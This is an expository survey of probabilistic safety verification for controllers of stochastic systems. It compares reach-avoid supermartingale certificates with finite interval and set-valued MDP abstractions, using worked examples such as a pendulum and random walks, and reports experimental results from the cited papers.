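On a larger version of the linear system, one of the two tasks with three state variables, the full method certified a probability of 99.9999% in 454 seconds on average. With only logRASMs, the program reached the same threshold in about 20 minutes, and with only tighter bounds it reached 90%.

In the other task, a robot has to drive around obstacles in two dimensions. The full method certified a probability of 99.99% in 400 seconds but failed at 99.9999%. The other versions failed even at 80%.

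For a drone with four state variables, Badings and colleagues report only preliminary experiments. The method certified thresholds up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only for 5 of the 10 seeds. They would have counted this as a failure on the smaller tasks. The logarithm removes most of the added difficulty of certifying a high threshold, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

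### Starting from other policies

In the main experiments, the initial policies came from PPO with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. Badings and colleagues also trained policies without this penalty, using four other reinforcement learning algorithms (TRPO, TQC, SAC and A2C) for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps. They then tried to certify a reach-avoid probability of 99.9999% for these policies on the two-dimensional tasks.

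Most combinations of algorithm and training length succeeded, but no single setting of the loss worked for all of them. One setting failed for 5 of the 12 combinations on the pendulum. Another worked for all 12 on the pendulum but failed on collision avoidance and on the hard layout for policies that TQC or SAC had trained for a million steps. Longer training also tended to slow certification. Badings and colleagues suggest that such policies may be over-trained for reward, which doesn't fully capture the reach-avoid specification.

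They conclude that the method is reasonably robust to the choice of initial policy. However, the learner also retrains the policy, so a success may mean that it repaired a poor initial policy. No experiment held the policy fixed, so the results don't show how many of the initial policies already met the specification.

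## Certificates for continuous time and for tasks with several stages

The certificates so far are proofs about the pendulum's equations, which give its state only at discrete time steps. A real rod also moves between steps, so it could enter the unsafe set and leave it again before the next step, and the certificate would still be valid. If noise acts continuously, this can happen quite often. For example, if a particle moves purely at random and its distance from the unsafe set at two successive steps equals one standard deviation of its movement per step, the probability that it entered the set in between is e^(−2), or 13.5%.

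The step equations are also only an approximation. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example of a variable that moves towards zero at a rate of half its current value. After one time unit, 50% of the initial value remains on average in a model with steps of one unit, but 61% remains in continuous time, because the rate falls as the value shrinks.

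### From average steps to average rates

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a system that moves continuously under continuous noise:

dX = f(X, π(X)) dt + g(X) dW

The drift f is the predictable part of the movement, and the diffusion g is the strength of the noise. W is Brownian motion, whose change over a period h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h. The policy π updates its action continuously here, whereas a computer running it would do so at intervals.

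A certificate for such a system needs a counterpart to the expected change of V in one step. Over a short period h, a single state variable changes by about f·h + g·ΔW, where ΔW is the change in W. V then changes by about V′·(f·h + g·ΔW) + ½·V″·g²·(ΔW)². On average ΔW is zero and (ΔW)² is h, so V changes at an average rate of

GV(x) = f·V′(x) + ½·g²·V″(x).

G is called the infinitesimal generator. With several variables, GV contains one drift term for each variable and one second-derivative term for each pair. Neustroev and colleagues leave out the terms for pairs of different variables. This is correct only if the noise in different variables is uncorrelated, as it is in both of their test systems. Kong and colleagues use the full formula.

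We can try this on a continuous analogue of the five-state walk. A particle starts at 1 and drifts towards the target at 0 with speed 0.5, subject to noise of strength 1. Position 4 is unsafe. For V(x) = x, the second derivative is zero and GV is −0.5 everywhere. For V(x) = e^(k(x−1)), GV is (−0.5·k + 0.5·k²)·V, which is negative if k lies between 0 and 1. As k approaches 1, the value at position 4 approaches e³, or about 20, and the lower bound on the reach-avoid probability approaches 95.0%, compared with a true probability of 96.8%.

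Certificates for systems without noise have only the drift term. With that term alone, GV would be negative for every positive k, and k = 5 would appear to prove a probability of 99.99997%.

Noise can also help, as in an example from Neustroev and colleagues where X grows at a rate of 0.4·X and the policy adds noise of strength σ·X. If σ is above about 0.89, X shrinks to zero with probability 1, although its average still grows. For σ = 1, the function V(x) = x^0.1 shows this because its generator is −0.005·V at every positive x. The generator is negative because of its second-derivative term, so a certificate that ignores this term could not show that X shrinks to zero.

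### The conditions in continuous time

Neustroev and colleagues keep the other RASM conditions, with the level written as β, and replace the expected decrease with a condition on the generator. If the sets don't change over time, there has to be a fixed ζ > 0 such that

GV(x) ≤ −ζ

at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ β. The reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − 1/β. The proof is nearly the same as in discrete time and uses a continuous-time version of Ville's inequality. V must have continuous second derivatives, which rules out ReLU networks but allows tanh, sigmoid and softplus units. The general theorem also covers targets and unsafe sets that move over time.

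Like the discrete-time proof, the continuous-time proof requires the system to stay where V is defined. Neustroev and colleagues assume that it does, while Kong and colleagues define the edge of the state space as unsafe.

Neustroev and colleagues also want the system to stay in the target after reaching it. They add two lower levels, α_S < β_S < 1. V must be at least β_S on the target's boundary and at most α_S in some inner region. GV must be negative in the rest of the target. They conclude that a run stays in the target forever with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S.

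This second bound has a gap. Ville's inequality applies only if V doesn't rise on average after the run has reached the inner region, and no condition restricts V inside that region. A run can therefore leave it and return any number of times, with a new chance of escaping from the target each time. The gap would close if V also didn't rise on average inside the inner region, but this is possible only if the noise vanishes somewhere in the target. The paper assumes a resting point without noise, but its pendulum has noise of the same strength everywhere. During each second in the target, that noise has at least a fixed positive chance of pushing the velocity out of the target's range. The rod therefore eventually leaves the target with probability 1, so no positive bound on staying forever can be correct for it. The reach-avoid bound doesn't depend on the stay conditions.

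### Bounding the derivatives of a network

Checking the generator is easier than checking an expected next value in that the verifier doesn't have to divide the noise into cells, because GV depends only on the derivatives of V at the state itself. However, the verifier has to bound the first and second derivatives over whole regions.

The chain rule expresses every derivative of a network in terms of its weights and activations. The formula for GV is therefore a larger network with the same weights, and interval bound propagation works on it as on any other network.

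For the particle with drift −0.5 and noise of strength 1, let V be the softplus function ln(1 + e^x). Its first derivative is the sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and its second is s·(1 − s), so GV = −0.5·s + 0.5·s·(1 − s). This simplifies to −0.5·s², which is always negative. But interval arithmetic bounds s and 1 − s separately. For x between −1 and 1, both lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so the upper bound on GV is −0.13 + 0.27 = 0.13 and the check fails. For x between 0 and 1, the bound is −0.07 and the check passes. The other half has to be split further, and four intervals in total are enough.

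Neustroev and colleagues do the same in two dimensions. Their verifier starts with 200 or 400 cells per axis and splits each failing cell into four, up to a fixed depth. They observed that cells often failed at first, because the bounds on the generator are much looser than those on V.

They tested the method on two systems with fixed policies. One is a pendulum that starts within 45 degrees of hanging straight down and has to swing up to within 90 degrees of upright. Its neural policy was trained on a version without noise. The other is a two-variable geometric Brownian motion, whose noise is proportional to its state. The required probability was 90% each for reach-avoid and for staying. They trained the certificate for β = 40, or 97.5%, to leave the verifier some margin.

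The program found certificates for both systems, with five runs on each. The pendulum needed 3.2 rounds of verification on average, at 15 seconds per round, and the other system needed 11.2 rounds at 21 seconds. There was no earlier method to compare with.

### Training on the worst case

Kong and colleagues need no separate verifier, because their loss adds up the worst possible violations over all cells. For the decrease condition, the violation in a cell is the upper bound on GV plus a small margin, or zero if that sum is negative. A loss of zero proves that V is valid. Conversely, Kong and colleagues prove that if a network meets all the conditions strictly, its loss becomes zero once the cells are small enough.

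They compared their method with that of Neustroev and colleagues at a threshold of 95%, after removing the stay conditions from the older program. The times and cell counts are averages over five runs.

| System | Time, 2025 method | Cells | Time, 2026 method | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 129 s | 49,306 | 423 s | 9,227 |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 2 variables | 54 s | 92,911 | 14 s | 607 |
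| The same, 3 variables | out of memory | 434,186 | 11 min | 7,319 |
| The same, 4 variables | not run | – | 71 min | 61,228 |
| The same, 5 variables | not run | – | 32 h | 342,208 |

The newer method needs far fewer cells, probably because training on the bounds tends to produce networks with tight bounds. But it took more than three times as long on the pendulum. Adding a fifth variable multiplied the running time by 27, so the method only postpones the exponential growth. Geometric Brownian motion is also a fairly easy test, because the policy always pushes the system inwards and, with three or more variables, the unsafe set is only a corner of the state space.

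For systems with more variables, Kong and colleagues offer a statistical variant. They train V in the usual way and then freeze every layer except the last, which makes V and GV linear in the remaining weights. Their decrease condition applies everywhere outside the target and unsafe sets, not just where V is below β, so the region where it applies doesn't depend on V. A linear program can therefore find the weights that give the largest β while meeting all the conditions at many random states.

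On a ten-variable system with a million random states, this took 94 seconds and gave a β that corresponds to a reach-avoid probability of 99.999%. With a confidence of 1 − 10^(−9), the conditions hold except on a set that a random state falls in with probability at most 0.013%. But the theorem needs them to hold everywhere, so this doesn't prove any reach-avoid probability. The exceptional set may also be wide, because in ten dimensions a cube with 0.013% of the volume of a larger cube has sides 41% as long.

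### Splitting a task into stages

A long task can also make a single certificate hard to find. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) return to discrete time and divide such a task into an acyclic graph. Its nodes are regions of the state space, and each edge is a reach-avoid task of getting from one region to the next without entering that edge's unsafe set. Each edge has its own policy and RASM, and the system switches policies when it reaches the next region.

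The bounds for successive edges multiply. An edge's certificate covers every state in its starting region, so it doesn't matter where in that region the previous stage ends. It also doesn't matter that a RASM guarantees nothing after the first visit to its target, because another policy takes over at that moment. If several routes lead to a region, the algorithm keeps the best one:

- The start region has the bound 1.
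- The bound for any other region v is the largest value of p(u, v)·Bound(u) over all edges from a region u to v, where p(u, v) is the proved probability for that edge.

The algorithm processes the regions in topological order. It skips edges from regions whose bound has fallen below the required threshold, which avoids a lot of training.

The test environment is a three-by-three grid of rooms, with walls as unsafe sets and random noise in every step. An agent has to get from the bottom left room to the top right. A single policy reaches the bottom right room with a proved probability of 57.7%. Going through the bottom middle room gives 75.1% · 71.4% = 53.6%, so the algorithm would keep the direct edge. But the program couldn't certify the way up from the bottom right room, so that room was a dead end.

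The route that worked goes up one room (72.3%), across to the right-hand side (61.5%) and up again (74.5%), with a proved probability of 33.0% for the whole task. The original RASM method, applied to the whole task at once, did not prove a probability for it, and its policy sometimes hit a wall.

The combined policy never touched a wall in the simulated runs that Žikelić and colleagues show, so 33% is probably far below the true probability. Loose bounds get looser when multiplied, and ten stages at 90% each give only 35%. Tighter bounds for each edge would fix this. Badings and colleagues later proved bounds of 99.9999% on other two-dimensional tasks, and three stages at that level would have a combined bound of 99.9997%.

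Žikelić and colleagues tighten the bound somewhat. Let λ be the smallest value of V on the unsafe set. If V shrinks on average to at most γ times its value in every step, and no run can reach the unsafe set in fewer than N steps, the failure probability is at most γ^N/λ instead of 1/λ. In their example, with γ = 0.99 and a Lipschitz constant of 5 for V, the proved probability for λ = 100 rises from 99% to 99.87%. But these values can't occur together in their environment. With a Lipschitz constant of 5, V can only rise from 1 to 100 over a distance of almost 20, and the nine rooms measure only 3 by 3. If a wall is 0.4 away and each step covers at most 0.1, N is 4 and the failure bound shrinks by only 4%.

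### Tasks that never end

A graph without cycles can't express a task such as returning to a charging station infinitely often. This task is an omega-regular property, meaning that a finite automaton can recognise the infinite runs that satisfy it. A RASM can't prove this property because its guarantee ends at the first visit.

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) introduced the first certificate for all omega-regular properties, a function of both the system's state and the automaton's state. Its conditions resemble those given earlier for value functions. In the charging station example, its value must fall by at least ε on average whenever the robot is away from the station, and may rise by a limited amount when the robot is there. More complicated properties need several such functions. The certificate proves only that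 the property holds with probability 1, so it cannot be used for a robot that has any chance of getting stuck.

Two groups published versions for lower probabilities in April and May 2025. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) adds a region I and a nonnegative function V₀ that doesn't rise on average inside I and is at least 1 outside it. By Ville's inequality, the system leaves I with probability at most V₀(x₀). The other functions need to meet their conditions only inside I. Runs that stay in I satisfy the property with probability 1, so the system satisfies it with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀).

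The main example is a gambler who starts with 10 euros and wins or loses one euro per round, with probabilities of 51% and 49%. The probability of eventual ruin is (49/51)^10, or 67.03%. To prove a lower bound, let I contain all fortunes below some y, and let V₀ be the probability of reaching y before 0. The second function, y − x, falls by 0.02 on average per round, so the gambler can't remain between 0 and y forever. The bound is 62% for y = 50, 66% for y = 100 and 67.02% for y = 200. In theory, such certificates can get arbitrarily close to the true probability if the probability-1 part can be proved. A certificate for the opposite property also gives an upper bound. For a gambler with 50 euros, the probability of eventually staying above 100 forever without first dropping below 10 is between 80% and 81%.

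*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a different safety function. The function starts at or below a negative number η and is at least 0 wherever the automaton can no longer accept the run. At each step it falls by ε on average, and its change must always lie in an interval of length M. The failure probability is then at most exp(8·η·ε/M²).

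They apply it to a walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves by a random amount between −2 and 1 at each step, but freezes if it passes 100. The walk must keep returning to the numbers at or below zero. The function 5x/16 − 9 starts below −8 and falls by 5/32 per step on average, and its changes fit in an interval of length 1. The failure probability is therefore at most e^(−10), so the walk succeeds with probability at least 99.995%. A linear function is enough because the limit on each step makes the probability bound exponential, whereas a RASM has to grow exponentially itself.

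Their automata may also be nondeterministic. To check that a run eventually stays in a region forever, the certificate must then include a rule for choosing a moment after which the run never leaves the region. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy use deterministic automata, which need no such rule, but their certificates may need more functions.

Henzinger and colleagues proved a probability of 99.99% for all eleven of their tasks, which were all one-dimensional random walks, in times from 0.35 seconds to about three minutes. Both groups' programs search for polynomials of a fixed degree and require systems and controllers that polynomials can describe, so neither program handles a neural policy, although the theorems would allow one. A neural version would require training at least two certificate networks and checking their conditions once for each state of the automaton. For the pendulum with a three-state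 automaton, the check would cover up to three copies of the grid.

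## The case for a finite model

Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* that certificates are hard to find and that general methods for computing them are still a research topic. Badings has also worked on certificates, having led the work on logRASMs.

Riccardi and colleagues prefer to build a finite model of the system and compute the probability on that model. The computation always gives a lower and an upper bound on the true probability, although the bounds may be far apart.

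### Building the model

For a neural policy, the construction has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells, so that each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside the target set, and likewise for the unsafe set. Everything outside the state space becomes one more unsafe cell.
2. For each cell, compute a box that contains every action the policy takes there. The bounding methods that verifiers use for certificate networks also work for this.
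3. For each pair of cells, compute the smallest and the largest probability of moving from the first to the second in one step. The minimum and maximum range over all states in the first cell and all actions in its box.

The result is an interval MDP. Riccardi and colleagues designed the third step to verify a whole set of actions per cell, so that a controller could later pick the action that uses the least energy. Their theorem holds for every policy whose actions stay inside the boxes, including a neural network.

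For example, in one pendulum cell the angle and the velocity both lie between 0.30 and 0.31. If the policy's actions there lie between −0.065 and −0.060, the next velocity without noise is between −0.028 and 0.028, and the noise can shift it by up to 0.02 either way. The next angle is between 0.287 and 0.323. If all cells have sides of 0.01, the next state can lie in up to 50 cells (ten velocity ranges times five angle ranges).

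The probability of landing in any one of these 50 cells is at most about 33%. The lower bound is 0 for all of them, because for each cell the boxes contain some state and action from which the noise can't carry the rod there. This is mostly due to the uncertainty about the action, since a difference of 0.005 in the action changes the next velocity by 0.04, which is the full range of the noise.

These intervals are wide but still useful. The probabilities of the 50 cells must sum to 1, and the velocity is below 0.05 in all of them. So we can use the model to prove that the policy stops the rod almost completely in one step.

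### Value iteration against the worst choice

The five-state walk shows how to compute a bound from intervals. It starts at 1, with the target at 0 and the unsafe position at 4. Suppose we know only that the probability of a step up lies between 0.2 and 0.3, so the probability of a step down lies between 0.7 and 0.8.

Value iteration starts with a value of 1 at the target and 0 at every other position. Each round replaces the value of every position between the ends with the lowest expected next value that the intervals allow. To find this minimum, we give each possible next position its smallest probability, then distribute the remaining probability, starting with the next position that has the lowest value. At position 1, the smallest probabilities are 0.7 for a step down and 0.2 for a step up. The remaining 0.1 goes to the step up, because position 2 has a lower value than the target.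 The worst choice is therefore 0.7 down and 0.3 up, as it is at positions 2 and 3.

The first round gives position 1 a value of 0.7. The second gives position 2 a value of 0.7·0.7 = 0.49, and the third raises position 1 to 0.7 + 0.3·0.49 = 0.847. After nine rounds, the value of position 1 is 0.946. The value after k rounds is the worst-case probability of reaching the target within k steps, so it is a valid lower bound even if we stop early.

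For this small walk, we can also compute the limit directly. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the final values at positions 1 to 3:

x₁ = 0.7 + 0.3·x₂

x₂ = 0.7·x₁ + 0.3·x₃

x₃ = 0.7·x₂

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives x₂ = 0.49 + 0.42·x₂. So x₂ is 0.49/0.58 = 0.845, and x₁ is 0.953. For the upper bound, we replace the worst choice with the best, 0.8 down and 0.2 up. Then x₂ = 0.64 + 0.32·x₂, so x₂ is 0.941 and x₁ is 0.988.

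| Starting position | Lower bound | Probability if a step up has probability 0.25 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 67.5% | 75.3% |

The bounds hold even if the upward probability changes from step to step, as long as it stays between 0.2 and 0.3. They need this property to apply to a continuous system, which may be at a different point of a cell on each visit.

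### What the bounds can decide

For the walk from position 1, the interval from 95.3% to 98.8% proves that the reach-avoid probability meets a threshold of 95% but not a threshold of 99%. A RASM could only prove that it meets the 95% threshold.

A threshold of 97% remains undecided, but the gap between the bounds shows that the model is too coarse. If smaller cells narrow the upward probability to between 0.24 and 0.26, the bounds become 97.1% and 97.8%, which proves that the threshold is met. Each cell has its own two bounds, so in a larger model a program can split only the cells where the gap is large.

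Defenders of finite models also mention the available software. Riccardi and colleagues note that the established model checkers PRISM and Storm already implement value iteration against the worst choice. These programs can handle much more than reach-avoid properties. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for all omega-regular properties. The algorithms combine each state of the model with each state of an automaton that tracks the property, then analyse the combined model.

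Gracia and Lahijanian go further in *Beyond Interval MDPs*. They call barrier certificates more conservative than finite models and often limited to properties with a deadline. The restriction to deadlines doesn't apply to RASMs, and Žikelić and colleagues make the same criticism of finite models.

A finite model avoids the risk of failed training, but its bounds can still be almost useless. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's tests, a vehicle with three state variables had to reach a target among obstacles. An interval MDP with 27,001 states gave an average lower bound of 4.8% and an average upper bound of 97.6% on the probability of success. In simulation, the vehicle succeeded in 86.6% of runs.

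### Tighter models than intervals

Intervals can be loose even if each one is as narrow as possible, because they bound the probability of each next cell separately. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a system whose noise they divide into five pieces, each with probability 1/5. From a given cell, the first piece always leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. Any single cell can be missed, so every lower bound is 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6, which only one piece can reach, and 2/5 for the others.

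These intervals allow the worst-case choice to put probability 1/5 on cell 1, 2/5 on cell 2 and 2/5 on cell 3, with none on the other cells. The real system can't do this, because the fifth piece of noise always leads to cell 5 or 6.

Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative is a set-valued MDP. Each piece of noise leads to a set of cells with its exact probability, and the worst choice may only pick a cell within that set. The new value of a cell is then

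Σ P(c) · (the lowest value among the cells that noise piece c can reach),

where the sum runs over all pieces c. If the values of cells 1 to 6 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the interval model gives a lower bound of 0.62 and an upper bound of 0.88. The set-valued model gives 0.70 and 0.80. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, the set-valued bounds are never looser than the interval bounds.

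The table shows the average gap between the lower and upper bounds, in percentage points, for the largest models they tested of each system.

| System | State variables | States in the model | Gap, interval MDP | Gap, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2 | 5,626 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Vehicle with friction | 3 | 27,001 | 49.7 | 26.0 |
| Temperature in four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | 15.0 | 2.1 |

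The temperature example used a controller fixed in advance, as in verifying a given policy. For the vehicles, the program also chose the actions. In all three cases, simulated success rates were closer to the upper bound than to the lower one, so most of the remaining gap between the bounds comes from the lower bound being too low.

Memory limits how fine a model can be, since a naive program stores two numbers for every pair of cells. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by storing separate probabilities for each state variable. A robot with four state variables and 30 divisions per variable has 810,000 cells. Storing all pairs takes 1.3 trillion numbers per action, while storing each variable separately takes 194 million. Both programs compared in the paper skip transitions that can't occur, so the measured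 saving was smaller, with memory use falling from 80 gigabytes to 3.4.

Their model with 810,000 cells gave a lower bound of 86.8% on the probability that the robot reaches its target. For a pendulum with a weak motor that has to swing up from the bottom, 40,000 cells gave a lower bound of 90.8%. In both cases, the program chose the actions itself, without a neural policy. It also estimated the transition probabilities from samples, so the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

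Storing the variables separately requires independent noise in each of them. The pendulum in the earlier sections doesn't have independent noise, because the noise in its velocity also affects its next angle. We can fix this by replacing the angle a with a − 0.05·v. The next value of the new variable is a + 0.01·w₁, which doesn't depend on the velocity noise w₂. However, some edges of the target and unsafe sets then no longer line up with the grid.

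### Do the errors accumulate?

Whether approximation errors add up over time, as Žikelić and colleagues object, depends on how the model handles them.

Suppose we model the walk with an upward probability of 0.25 and know that the real value is within 0.05 of this. Each step can then add up to 5 percentage points of error to the probability of success, so the result for N steps may be wrong by up to 5·N points. The model reaches the target within three steps with probability 89.1%, so the real walk does so with probability at least 74.1%. For five steps, the model's probability rises to 94.3%, but the proved bound drops to 69.3%. After twenty steps, the possible error is 100 points and the bound is useless. To keep the total error within one point over a thousand steps, we would need an error of at most 0.001 points per step, and therefore much smaller cells.

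The objection is therefore correct for methods that compute the error separately and subtract it at the end. Haesaert and Soudjani (2018), who work on finite models, write in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* that a deviation in the transition probabilities generally causes a larger error as the time horizon grows. They developed a robust method for unlimited time horizons for this reason.

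The interval model uses the same information about the walk and proves 95.3% over unlimited time. Adding up 5 points per step treats every deviation as turning a success into a failure, even in runs that have already reached the target. Value iteration counts a deviation only to the extent that it lowers the chance of success from the current position. Nazeri and colleagues explain that interval models already include the variation within each cell, so there is no separate error to add.

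However, a bound over unlimited time requires that the worst choice can't keep the system away from the target forever. This can fail for the robot from the first section, which moves 0.01 forward or back at each step. If the cells are 0.1 wide, a robot in the middle of a cell can't leave it in one step, so the smallest probability of leaving is 0 and the worst choice keeps the robot there forever. The lower bound on the probability of reaching the target is then 0, although the real robot reaches it with probability 1. Smaller cells don't help until they are as narrow as the robot's step. At a width of exactly 0.01, every step leads to a neighbouring cell with a known probability.

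Bahmani and colleagues call a model stable if every transition that can occur has a lower bound above 0. In a stable model, the worst choice can make a transition unlikely but can't block it. The analysis is then much simpler, because standard methods for ordinary Markov decision processes can determine which properties hold with probability 1. In an unstable model, the worst choice can remove transitions, so the analysis is more like solving a game against an opponent. The model containing the pendulum cell above is unstable because all of the cell's lower bounds are 0.

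Nazeri and colleagues can't rule out a transition merely because it never appears in their samples, so their upper bound on the probability of each possible transition is above 0. The worst-case probabilities within the bounds can then give the system a small chance of entering the unsafe set at every step, in which case the model can't be used to prove a positive probability of staying safe forever. It can still be used to prove reach-avoid bounds, because what happens after a run reaches the target doesn't matter.

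The objection applied to most of the earlier work on neural policies. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Edoardo Bacci and David Parker's 2020 program MOSAIC verified safety only up to a deadline. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) used interval MDPs for stochastic neural policies, but again for a limited number of steps. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a deadline and works backwards, computing a lower bound for each cell at each time step.

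### Grouping states by what the policy does

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) considers only avoidance. It bounds the probability that a system controlled by a neural policy ever enters an unsafe state, starting from the worst initial state and with no deadline. The system's state variables are integers within fixed ranges, and the policy picks from a finite list of actions.

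The program groups together states that satisfy the same predicates, which are linear conditions such as x + y ≤ 1, instead of dividing the states with a grid. An SMT solver designed for neural networks then determines which actions the policy takes somewhere in each group and which groups these actions can lead to. The resulting model includes everything the real system can do, so its highest failure probability is an upper bound on the real system's.

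The program starts with a single predicate, which separates unsafe states from all others, and adds more as needed. If the model's failure probability is above the permitted limit, the program collects paths to the unsafe states until their total probability exceeds the limit. It then checks whether the real system can follow these paths. There are several reasons why it may not:

- The system's own rules may make a path impossible.
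- The policy may choose a different action at some state along the path.
- Each path may be possible, but only from a different initial state. If two paths have probability 5% each and start from different states in the same group, the model adds them up to 10%, although neither state has a failure probability of 10%.

In each case, the program adds predicates that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together, then starts again. Since there are finitely many states, this process must end, though it may take too long to be practical.

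Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of task and policy, with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. The tasks were stacking blocks, solving a sliding-tile puzzle and transporting packages. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. The program finished 16 of the 32 cases, and the table shows a selection.

| Task | Units per hidden layer | Proved range of the failure probability | Time |
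|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 37–41% | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 17–19% | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 27–30% | 4.0 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 95–100% | 8.7 hours |
| Transport | 32 | 10–100% | not finished |

None of these policies is safe by ordinary standards, since the lowest upper bound in all 32 cases is 19%. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the program proved a failure probability of at least 95%. We would have learned nothing about these ten policies by searching for a certificate, because no certificate for a useful safety bound exists.

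The experiments also qualify the argument that established software can analyse finite models. Vinzent and colleagues translated the policies and tasks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Storm solved one case in 180 seconds, and the other four solved none. The new program solved the same case in less than 80 seconds. General model checkers can analyse a finite model once it exists, but building one from a neural policy requires specialised methods. Vinzent and colleagues leave systems with continuous state variables, such as the pendulum, to future work.

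## Which approach comes closer to the true probability, and at what cost

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that certificates and finite models both approximate dynamic programming, which derives the probability for runs of a given length from the probability for runs one step shorter.

### The calculation behind both methods

Let Fₖ(x) be the probability that a run from state x enters the unsafe set within k steps without having reached the target. F₀(x) is 1 at unsafe states and 0 everywhere else. For longer runs, Fₖ₊₁(x) is 1 if x is unsafe, 0 if x is in the target, and otherwise

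Fₖ₊₁(x) = E[Fₖ(f(x, π(x), w))].

A computer can't carry this out exactly for a continuous system, because each round needs an integral at infinitely many states. Both methods therefore replace Fₖ with a function that is easier to handle and never lies below it.

A certificate does this with a single function for all k. Take a RASM V for threshold p and let U = (1−p)·V. U is never negative and is at least 1 on the unsafe set, so it lies above F₀. Suppose it also lies above Fₖ. At a state outside the target where U is below 1, the decrease condition gives

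U(x) ≥ E[U(f(x, π(x), w))] ≥ E[Fₖ(f(x, π(x), w))] = Fₖ₊₁(x).

Where U is at least 1, it is at least as large as any probability, so U is an upper bound on Fₖ for every k. The argument still works if we count every state where U is at least 1 as unsafe. The constant ε guarantees that every run that avoids the unsafe states reaches the target, so U is also an upper bound on the probability of failing in any way, including by never reaching either the target or an unsafe state.

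A finite model instead computes the rounds one by one, but keeps only one number per cell, the highest value that the right-hand side can take anywhere in that cell. By the same induction, the resulting piecewise constant function lies above Fₖ. An interval MDP loosens this bound a little further by bounding each transition probability separately. If value iteration has converged, the resulting upper bound on the failure probability doesn't rise on average outside the target, so it is itself a kind of barrier function. From the start of the five-state walk, the true failure probability is 2.5%, the interval model's bound is 4.7%, and the simplest RASM's bound is 25%.

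*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) also starts from dynamic programming, and uses it to show that the usual barrier conditions for tasks with a deadline are stricter than necessary at unsafe states, where the failure probability is already 1. Relaxing the conditions at those states gives tighter bounds.

### Barrier functions with a deadline stop short of the truth

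Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that the bound from a finite model converges to the true safety probability as the cells shrink, and argue that barrier functions in general have no such guarantee. They consider systems that must avoid the unsafe set for a fixed number of steps H. Here, a barrier function B may rise by up to a constant β per step on average. If B is at most η on the initial states and at least 1 on the unsafe ones, the failure probability is at most η + β·H.

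β must be at least as large as the rise at the worst state in the entire safe set, and the bound is calculated as if this rise occurred at every step of every run.

In the example, a particle starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and gets a random push with standard deviation 0.1 at each step. It has to stay between −1 and 1 for 10 steps. This is close to the easiest problem of its kind, because there is no policy, the noise is Gaussian, and the system has only one variable.

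| Method | Proved probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.1% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 82.75% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 | 83.86% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 16 | 83.86% |
| Neural barrier, two layers of 32 units | 80.2% |
| Interval model, 20 cells | 75.1% |
| Interval model, 100 cells | 97.5% |
| True value | 98.84% |

Raising the degree of the polynomial from 12 to 16 makes no difference, because the limit comes from the condition itself, not from the shape of the polynomials or a stuck optimiser. The proof of the bound η + β·H doesn't require runs to last exactly 10 steps. It holds for any rule for stopping the run, as long as runs last at most 10 steps on average. Suppose the particle starts at 0.25 and we stop the run when it drops below about 0.19 or leaves the safe region. These runs last about 10 steps on average, and about 13%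 of them end outside the safe region. So η + β·H is at least about 13% for every barrier function of this kind, and none can prove more than about 87%, a limit the polynomials had nearly reached.

A certificate that can change at each step avoids this problem in principle, because it can match the exact values Fₖ. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* derives such certificates from the same recursion. The search must then find a function of both state and time.

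### What convergence of the finite model requires

Laurenti and Lahijanian's convergence theorem assumes a box-shaped safe set with a uniform grid. It also assumes that the probability of landing in any given set changes by at most L·d when the state moves by d. To get within an error of e, it is then enough to have

(ℓ·H·L/e)ⁿ + 1

cells, where ℓ is the length of the box and n is the number of state variables.

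For the particle, ℓ is 2, H is 10 and L is about 4, so this formula requires about 8,000 cells for an error of one percentage point. In practice, 100 cells came within 1.4 points. Laurenti and Lahijanian call their rate conservative and recommend computing both a lower and an upper bound from the model to see how large the error is.

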